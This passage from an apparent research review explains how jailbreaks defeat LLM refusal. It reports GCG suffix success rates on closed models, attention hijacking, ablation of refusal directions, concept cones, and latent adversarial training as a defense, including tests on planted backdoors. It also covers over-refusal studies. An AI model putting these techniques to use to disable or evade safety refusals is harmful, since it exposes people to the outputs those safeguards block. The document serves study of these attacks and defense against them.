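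They then took suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on closed models with 388 new requests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Request alone | Best of three suffixes | At least one of four strings works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
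| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The fourth string joins the three suffixes. In the last column, the attacker gets several tries, and had a further advantage against PaLM-2 because any of eight sampled answers could count as a success. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs.

Results on newer open models vary widely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) optimized each suffix on one request and measured its success on many others. The average success rate was 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11.2% on Gemma-2-2B and 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker who runs a new search for each request does better. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used a faster variant of GCG on AdvBench requests and obtained average StrongREJECT scores, on a scale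 from 0 to 1, of 0.53 on Qwen3-8B and 0.34 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, and neither study attacked a closed one, so the results are weak evidence about today's commercial assistants.

### One suffix and eight attention heads

Arditi and colleagues made the first direct comparison between a suffix and the refusal direction. They took one adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses, and ran each request alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random strings served as a control, since any added text might slightly change the activations. At the last token before the answer, the activations had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction for the requests alone and with random strings. With the suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of 128 harmless instructions.

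To find out where the signal was lost, they looked at attention heads. Each layer's attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For token j, a head's output is a weighted sum

$$o_j = \sum_{i \le j} A_{j,i}\, v_i, \qquad \sum_{i \le j} A_{j,i} = 1$$

where v_i is a vector the head computes from token i and A_{j,i} is the weight it gives that token. Because the weights add up to one, more weight on some tokens means less on the rest. Suppose the request's tokens supply 4 units along the refusal direction for each unit of weight, and all other tokens supply none. If the weight on the request falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the head's contribution to the direction falls from 3.2 to 0.8.

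Arditi and colleagues measured how much each attention head wrote along the refusal direction on harmful requests, and selected the eight heads that wrote the most. Without a suffix, these heads attended mostly to the request. When an optimized suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and they wrote much less along the refusal direction. Random strings had no comparable effect.

Plausibly, the suffix draws attention away from the request, the heads then stop writing the refusal direction, and the model complies. But Arditi and colleagues only observed these changes together. They did not restore the attention to see whether refusal came back, and they caution that they studied one suffix on one model.

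### Blocking and restoring the flow from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the missing interventions, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, for which they had computed 1,200 suffixes. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked chosen groups of later tokens from attending to the suffix in every layer. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when they blocked the template tokens just before the answer, but blocking the answer tokens made a difference only occasionally.

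The suffix does more than produce the agreeing opening, such as "Sure", that GCG optimizes for. If that were its only effect, the block would work only by preventing that opening, and prefilling the opening would restore the attacks. With an agreeing opening prefilled, however, the same block still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also ran the reverse test, pairing 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. So the attack works only if these few tokens receive information from the suffix, and the attention outputs at these tokens are usually enough to make it work.

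To measure how far a suffix takes over, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the total attention output Y at the last template token into the parts Y_i that come from each earlier token. The share of a group of tokens T is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

and the shares of all tokens add up to one. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), then Y is (4, 0), and the shares are 12/16 = 0.75 and 4/16 = 0.25. GCG suffixes had a share more than 1.5 times that of the other additions they tried, which included random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. Hence their term for the effect, hijacking.

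Weakening the effect, by dividing the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's tokens to the template tokens by ten, also weakened the attack. On a set of 1,500 GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% on each model to 9.3% on Gemma-2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores fell by no more than one point. The test used existing suffixes, though, and an attacker who optimized new ones against this change might get around it.

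These experiments establish that the flow of attention matters, but they measure the size of the suffix's contribution and not its direction, so they don't show that the template tokens lose the refusal direction. The evidence for that link still comes from the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B and from experiments that act on the direction itself.

### Four kinds of attack on three models

Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, asked whether attacks other than suffixes also act on the refusal direction. They tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts) and a fixed set of handwritten templates on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Starting from 400 harmful requests, they kept those for which an attack had succeeded and computed its average effect on the activations at each layer:

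$$r_{\mathcal{A}}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h^{(l)}(\mathcal{A}(x)) - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Here 𝒜(x) is the request x as rewritten by the attack, h is the activation at the last token of the user's turn, and D is the set of requests. The negative of the refusal direction points from harmful prompts toward harmless ones. For all four attacks on all three models, the shift's cosine similarity with this direction was well above that of a random comparison direction.

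A random direction is a weaker control than Arditi and colleagues' random strings. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a random direction is easy to beat. Any rewording of a harmful request might also move its activations somewhat toward those of ordinary prompts, whether or not the model still refuses. Yu and colleagues averaged only over successful attacks, so their measurement also can't show whether failed attacks move the activations less.

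Their second experiment tests causation. They ran the successful jailbreak prompts again, but held the component along the refusal direction at the average value it had for the original requests:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}h) + \bar{r}$$

The subtraction is directional ablation, and adding r̄ restores the component that harmful requests normally have. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and harmful requests normally have a component of 7 along it, an attack that produces the activation (3, −1, 2) has lowered the component to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Restoration gives (6.6, 3.8, 2), whose component is 3.96 + 3.04 = 7, and leaves the attack's other changes in place. With restoration, success rates fell steeply for all four attacks on all three models. Yu and colleagues conclude that ablating the refusal direction is a general mechanism of jailbreaks.

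The experiment shows that these attacks can't succeed while the component stays at its usual harmful level, but it's harder to settle whether they succeed by lowering it. Adding the direction makes models refuse even questions about yoga, so restoring it might override a jailbreak that works by some other route. A good check would be to apply the same restoration to harmless requests and count refusals. The paper's appendix comes close to this, reporting that MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely changed, with Llama-3-8B going from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench. But if the addition experiments are right, holding the direction at its harmful level should make a model refuse many of MT-Bench's ordinary questions. The appendix text describes restoration, while its table labels the edited models as ablated. If the scores come from ablation, the small change is unsurprising, but the scores don't measure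 what restoration does to harmless requests.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with better controls, although with different directions. They had language models write pairs of stories about 1,036 opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, and took a difference-in-means vector for each pair. GCG suffixes moved the activations at the last token before the answer toward concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. The researchers then pushed against these shifts while the model answered. The average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing equally hard in random directions lowered the scores to 0.377 and 0.332, so about a third of the improvement on Qwen3-8B came from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. The models refused at most 0.6% of harmless Alpaca prompts, so the push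 did not work by making them refuse everything.

### Why some suffixes transfer

If suffixes work by moving activations away from refusal, suffixes that move them further should work on more requests. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, and they included failed attacks. For each of four models, they computed 100 GCG suffixes for each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

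For each pair they measured how far the request alone extends along the refusal direction, how far the suffix pushes it back, and how far the suffix moves it in all other directions combined. With x the activation for the request alone, x_s the activation with the suffix and r the refusal direction, the push is

$$\Delta = x \cdot r - x_s \cdot r$$

They then fitted a logistic regression that allows for some requests being easier to jailbreak and some suffixes being stronger in general. Each coefficient below is the change in the log-odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

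| Model | Push away from refusal | Request's own position along the direction | Shift in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.53 |

A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, so odds of 1 to 20 become roughly even. The push is the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own position matters more. The shift in other directions has a small effect whose sign depends on the model. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one explains under 5% of the variation in success on every model.

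Hijacking strength also predicts a suffix's success on new requests. Across 350 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.55 between a suffix's share of the attention output at layer 20 and the proportion of requests on which it jailbreaks the model. The relationship held even when they measured the share only on requests the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of compliance.

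Both groups also changed the search to see whether these quantities cause transfer. When Ball and colleagues rewarded the push, success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, and too large a reward lowered it to about 1%. Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded attention to the suffix, which had a larger effect. Average success on other requests rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, though only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The small gain from rewarding the push is a little surprising, given how well the push predicts success. One possible reason is that ordinary GCG already finds suffixes with a strong push.

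Transfer between models is less well explained. Suffixes made for Llama-3.2-1B worked on Qwen2.5-3B much more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted which ones worked. In the other direction, successes were so rare that no effect in the regression was significant.

### How harmfulness can stay readable under a suffix

These findings seem to conflict with an earlier result. *Representation Engineering* (2023) extracted a direction for harmfulness from Vicuna-13B, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions. The direction separated new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, with or without a GCG suffix. Yet the suffix reduced the model's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 99% to 16%. The paper concludes that the model still represents the instructions as harmful and complies for some other reason. Arditi and colleagues note the contrast with their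 own finding that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction.

Each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a suffix placed after the request can't change the activations of the request's own tokens. Whatever the model has computed there about harm is still available, and the suffix can affect only how later tokens use it. This fits the attention experiments, in which the template tokens stop attending to the request.

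The two studies also measured different things. A classifier's accuracy depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, while Arditi and colleagues measured the level itself. Suppose harmful prompts average 7 along some direction and harmless ones 1, and a suffix lowers both by 5. The averages become 2 and −4. A classifier can still separate them, because the gap is still 6, but the harmful prompts are now close to where the harmless ones used to be. If later layers trigger a refusal only above 4, for example, the model will comply.

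Harmfulness and refusal may also have different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations mainly reflect harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last template token. They also found that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

An intervention in *Representation Engineering* supports this reading, because it restored most refusals by strengthening harmfulness information that had survived the attack. The researchers amplified the harmfulness signal only where the model's activations already indicated harm. Under the GCG suffix, refusal of harmful instructions rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions the model followed fell from 98% to 92%.

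Some jailbreaks may not follow this pattern. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the refusal and harmfulness signals separately in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of successful attack. Prompts that give the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal high, while requests disguised as code lowered both. PAIR's rewrites lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, which is the opposite of what Yu and colleagues' account would suggest.

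The conflict may come from where each group measured. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn, close to where Chua and colleagues read harmfulness, so the "refusal feature" that PAIR lowered in the earlier study may have been partly a harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues also show their main results at layer 27 of 32, in the last fifth of the model. Arditi and colleagues had excluded those layers because directions there might represent only the wording of a refusal, so an active signal at that depth need not mean that the model is about to refuse.

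## Geometric studies of whether refusal is more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction mostly stops a chat model from refusing, but not that it is the only direction with this effect. A developer can train the model to refuse without that direction, which blocks every attack that works by removing a direction unless other directions also control refusal. In that case, an attacker can use one that the developer did not prepare for.

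### Searching for refusal directions with gradients

The difference-in-means method gives one vector for each layer and token, so it can't reveal several directions in the same place. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used a search instead. They kept the model's weights fixed, started from a random vector r, and adjusted r by gradient descent to lower

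$$L = w_1 L_{\text{ablate}} + w_2 L_{\text{add}} + w_3 L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term is low when the model answers harmful requests with r ablated, and the second is low when it refuses harmless requests with r added. The third measures how much ablating r changes the model's answers to harmless requests, and the w's weight the three terms. The search uses examples of the target answers, which the researchers generated by ablating or adding the ordinary difference-in-means direction.

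The tests covered models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Ablating the new directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means directions, with fewer side effects. Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 without the difference-in-means direction, but only to 67.9 without the new one. The average loss across the models was 40% smaller with the new directions. Some of the damage in the original experiments therefore probably came from other things mixed into the difference-in-means vector rather than from the loss of refusal.

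### Concept cones

The same search can look for a whole region of refusal directions. Take N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N, each of length 1, and combine them with coefficients that are never negative:

$$R_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This set is a cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues call it a concept cone if every direction in it controls refusal. For b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither entry is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). The definition excludes negative coefficients because subtracting a refusal vector weakens refusal.

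The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often ablating each one broke refusal. The weakest directions broke refusal much less often as the number of dimensions grew, though the decline was smaller in larger Qwen2.5 models. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the best answer worked better than ablating a single direction and randomly sampling the same number of answers. This advantage disappeared with many tries.

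A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone, so finding a cone doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the single direction (0.71, 0.71) exceeds 4, and a harmful request produces the activation (5, 5), with a component of 7.1. Ablating b₁ leaves (0, 5), whose component is about 3.5, so the model complies. Ablating b₂, or any direction between the two, also works, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone. In a five-dimensional cone centered on a direction with equal parts of each basis vector, ablating one basis vector would remove only a fifth of the component, which fits the weaker results in larger cones.

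### Representational independence

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions initially leaves an activation's component along the other unchanged, but later layers work from the altered activation and can change that component. Wollschläger and colleagues forced a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

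They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer l considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(v)}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(u)}, v)$$

where x_abl(v) is the activation when v is ablated throughout the model. Ablating one must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere.

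The researchers penalized departures from these equations and found several directions nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of each other. Each broke refusal more often than a random direction, although success declined as they added more to the set. On Gemma-2-2B, ablating these directions together worked better with each one included, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

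Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results show that the difference-in-means direction misses part of what controls refusal, but two directions can pass the test and still be parts of one signal. In the example above, ablating b₁ leaves the component along b₂ at 5, yet ablating either direction stops the refusal. The searches also used the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

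The researchers also tested whether prompts can affect a direction found this way, by running GCG with an extra reward for suppressing the first independent direction. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Prompts can therefore affect it. But the search also rewarded responses that opened by agreeing, so some of the jailbreaks may have worked in other ways.

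### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also turn down requests that aren't dangerous, such as those that are incomplete or need an ability the model lacks. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category from 32 prompts that a model should not simply answer and 32 benign ones.

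On Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity reached 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and was 0.13 for incomplete requests and a general set of unsafe requests. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.96 or more, so random variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences between categories.

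Nearly all of these directions come from subtracting an average over the same pool of benign prompts, which makes them similar whatever the model does. If two categories' averages and the benign average form an equilateral triangle, the two difference vectors meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The shared benign average can therefore produce a similarity of 0.5, even though unrelated directions in such a space are close to perpendicular, so interventions are better evidence than similarities.

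Joad and colleagues amplified each direction while the models answered 100 prompts they should refuse and 100 benign ones. At high strength, almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything, which left little room for differences between directions. Lower strengths on Gemma allowed a better comparison. Six of the directions, each at a strength of either 30 or 60, made the model refuse 65% to 71% of the benign prompts and 95% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse. The trade-off was nearly the same for these directions, although some needed more strength than others. On Qwen-7B, however, amplifying the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

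The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. When the researchers amplified Gemma's direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 refusals they classified cited the model's nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the request as unclear. The effect was weaker on Llama, where the first direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

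Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model still refused after ablation of one direction derived from safety prompts.

| Category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 |
| Incomplete request | 34 | 11 | 15 |
| Question with no determinate answer | 45 | 49 | 28 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45 | 38 | 28 |
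| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 |

Most of the non-safety figures lie between about 30% and 50%, while refusals of hate speech and crime nearly disappear. The comparison is cleanest for Gemma, because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused and reused them for the other two models. Some of the remaining refusals may have little to do with refusal training. A model that can't see an attached picture has to say so, and asking what an incomplete request means is a sensible reply. The classifier's refusal counts are least certain for such answers. It matched human labels 96.3% of the time when the labelers agreed with one another, but the labelers often disagreed about requests for clarification and partial help.

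The choice of prompts also strongly affected ablation. On Gemma, a direction from one set of 32 unsafe prompts stopped 1.8% of refusals across all categories, while one from another 32 prompts in the same dataset stopped 75.8%. A direction may therefore fail on other categories because it was poorly estimated, not because those categories rely on a separate mechanism. Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from all 11 categories stopped 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. However, their appendix lists these figures under other ways of choosing prompts and gives averages of only 35.0% to 45.8% for the plain mixture.

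### Over-refusal

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested whether weakening the usual refusal direction reduces over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. The test used harmless tasks that involve alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. Ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but reduced over-refusal by less. The average over-refusal direction varied from task to task and had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 with the usual one. Over-refusals also spread across more dimensions than correct refusals did. Steering adapted to each task removed over-refusal entirely and did less damage to correct refusals.

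### Features shared between kinds of refusal

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to see what different refusal directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature j has a fixed direction d_j and a strength z_j, which is zero for most features on any token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features at once. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. These names are guesses, and *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that a good description of when a feature is active may not predict the effect of amplifying it.

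Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign ones. In each of three Gemma layers, they listed the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each of 11 categories. Between 878 and 893 features per layer appeared on all 11 lists. Others appeared on only a few lists and matched particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers. The overlap is probably inflated because the lists are long and every category was compared with the same benign prompts. Still, amplifying only ten top features per category reproduced much the same trade-off, while amplifying random features had much weaker effects.

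*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division among seven types of harmful request. Of the 20 most influential features for each type, seven were common to all types in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing the common features broke refusal more effectively than suppressing the type-specific ones. The type-specific features seem to represent the harm itself and to act earlier. Suppressing them weakened the common features by about half (48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama), while suppressing a random set 100 times as large weakened them by 5% and 19%. The search considered only features close to the refusal direction, so it could have missed mechanisms that use other directions.

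Some refusal features may also act as backups. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) found refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. Other features concern only wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down the refusal direction near the end of Qwen3-1.7B into features for a refusal's opening words, apology, formal language and hedging.

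### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Zhao and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens. When a model accepted a harmful request, its internal representation resembled those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those of accepted harmless requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. Removing the template tokens after the instruction also reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

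They then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama-2. Llama-3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when they added the harmfulness direction and 100% when they added the refusal direction, so this experiment doesn't distinguish the two directions.

The researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "No" means that the request is harmless, but it also sounds like a refusal. A direction for harmfulness should therefore push the answer toward "Certainly", and a direction for refusal should push it toward "No".

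On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about whether the request was harmful from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it tended to produce "Certainly". The refusal direction thus seems to push the model toward agreement or disagreement, whatever the question. If it carried the judgment of harm, subtracting it should have made a harmless request seem even safer. The comparison is weakened by a difference in where the directions were added. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every input token because it had almost no effect otherwise.

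The harmfulness direction also varies more with the subject of the request than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests had an average similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model call every hateful or violent request harmless, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them.

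Separating the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal helps to sort jailbreaks by what they change. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks lower only the refusal signal, while some persuasive rewordings make harmful requests register as harmless. Ifebi and colleagues report that writing languages with non-Latin scripts in Latin letters can destroy the harmfulness signal before refusal begins. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 99% of harmful requests in romanized Korean.

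### Why removing one direction can be enough

One direction can switch refusal off if different kinds of refusal pass through a shared signal. Suppose an activation has three entries that represent the shared signal, a feature of dangerous requests, and a feature of incomplete requests, in that order, and the model refuses whenever the first entry is high. The direction for dangerous requests is then (1, 1, 0) and the direction for incomplete requests is (1, 0, 1), which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding enough of either direction causes refusal by raising the first entry, while the other entries can affect the wording.

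Ablation depends more on the exact direction. Suppose an incomplete request has the activation (4, 0, 4). Ablating the direction for dangerous requests leaves (2, −2, 4), so half of the shared signal remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Ablating (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 4) and removes the shared signal completely. This would explain why Joad and colleagues found that the directions had similar effects when added but often failed on other categories when ablated. It also fits the original experiment. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction whose removal reduced refusal most, which was probably close to the shared signal.

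The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found could each produce refusal separately, or they could be parts of a shared signal that the difference-in-means estimate misses. In either case, an attacker can break refusal without intervening on the estimated direction.

### What this means for a defense

A model trained to keep refusing when one estimated direction is removed can learn to rely on other directions, which this training does not protect. An attacker could then estimate a new direction from other prompts, search for one with gradients, or remove several at once. A fair test of such a defense has to include these attacks as well as removing the direction used in training.

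Protecting the refusal signal also won't help against a prompt that hides the harm, because such a prompt doesn't trigger a refusal. These studies examined ordinary chat models with at most 14 billion parameters, and defensive training can change the geometry, as latent adversarial training does. So the number of usable directions that remain in a defended model has to be measured on that model.

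## Training experiments with latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations while the model learns to behave well. This avoids the slow search for text attacks that makes ordinary adversarial training compute-intensive.

### The cost of training against suffixes

R2D2, the method that Mazeika and colleagues built around a pool of GCG prompts, trains for 500 steps. At each step, GCG improves eight of the prompts for five rounds against the current model. The model then learns from two losses on these prompts:

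$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the attack prompt, ỹ is the agreeing opening that GCG aims for, and y is a fixed refusal. The first loss falls as the agreeing opening becomes less likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations, protects general ability. Every 50 steps, a fifth of the attacks in the pool restart from scratch, which keeps the pool varied. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

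Besides requiring a lot of compute, R2D2 made the model's refusals depend too much on phrasing. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the trained model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they asked politely. Asking politely also got it to answer a plainly harmful request. The harmful prompts in its training data were mostly blunt commands, which the model had apparently learned to refuse. Tests such as MMLU didn't reveal this problem because they are usually run without the chat template, and the model refused much less without it.

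### Perturbing the input embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues kept R2D2's general plan but replaced the suffix search with small changes to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer. For each token i of the prompt, the attack adds a vector δ_i to the embedding E(v_i), subject to a limit on its length:

$$E(v_i) + \delta_i, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$$

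The researchers set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings and took ten gradient steps toward a harmful answer. The resulting embeddings usually match no real token, so they had to check whether the training also helped against attacks that use real text.

The researchers tested two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses losses like those of R2D2, including the one on harmless conversations. CAPO uses a preference loss that keeps the trained model close to the original by comparing the two, so it doesn't need the harmless conversations. The tests covered five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and 40 HarmBench requests. Both versions made the models more robust to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on average. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. None of the three attacks succeeded on Phi-3-mini after CAPO, although PAIR still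 worked well on it after CAT. When the researchers repeated CAPO on Gemma without the perturbations, robustness did not improve, so the extra refusal data alone can't explain the result.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models to calculate this correlation, so it is weak evidence that one kind of attack can substitute for the other.

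One perturbation takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the model, while five rounds of GCG take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward ones. Xhonneux and colleagues report that, over all of training, R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes as CAPO. This ratio may be too high. They count 166 million passes for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight prompts per step, which would need only about 10 million passes for the attacks. The ratio would then be closer to 20.

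*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes how training on perturbed embeddings can prepare a model for jailbreak prompts written as text, and uses the analysis to derive an extra loss term that improves the training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a variant called MixAT adds some real text attacks to the embedding perturbations and takes about as much compute as CAT.

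### Perturbing hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the perturbation into the hidden layers to address failures that no one has found yet. For example, a model may have a backdoor that makes it misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training data, and could search through text for a very long time without finding it.

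Such failures may be easier to reach through hidden activations because many different inputs lead to similar activations. Suppose a certain phrase raises one feature in layer 4, and the later layers produce the failure whenever this feature is high. A search over prompts has to find the phrase, but an optimizer that works on layer 4 can use gradients to raise the feature on any prompt. Training can then correct how the later layers respond.

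Write π_θ(y | x, δ) for the probability of the answer y to prompt x when δ is added to the activations. Untargeted LAT, the form that Casper and colleagues used, is then

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \delta_i)$$

The inner step makes the desired answer as unlikely as possible, without aiming for any particular bad answer, and the outer step then makes the desired answer likely again.

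LAT can perturb activations in ways that no text input would. This may protect the model against unknown failures, but training against situations that never arise may also make it less capable. Casper and colleagues limited this problem by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch. They used the perturbations to prepare the model for unfamiliar inputs, and they state that they did not aim to stop an attacker who can edit activations.

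The results on language models were mixed. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, along with a general tendency to produce undesirable text, and then trained the model separately on two clean datasets with perturbations at layer 4 of 32. On BeaverTails, LAT was better than embedding perturbations at removing harmful text but worse at removing the backdoors. On Anthropic's preference data, LAT was better at removing the backdoors. With some settings, every kind of perturbation they tried, including random noise, made a backdoor stronger. LAT did much better on image classifiers, where it beat ordinary adversarial training against 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. The study did not test jailbreaks.

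### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a specific goal. They trained on harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer ỹ and a refusal y. They generated the prompts with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with a model that had little refusal training, and the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each training step has two parts.

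First, the inner attack looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely:

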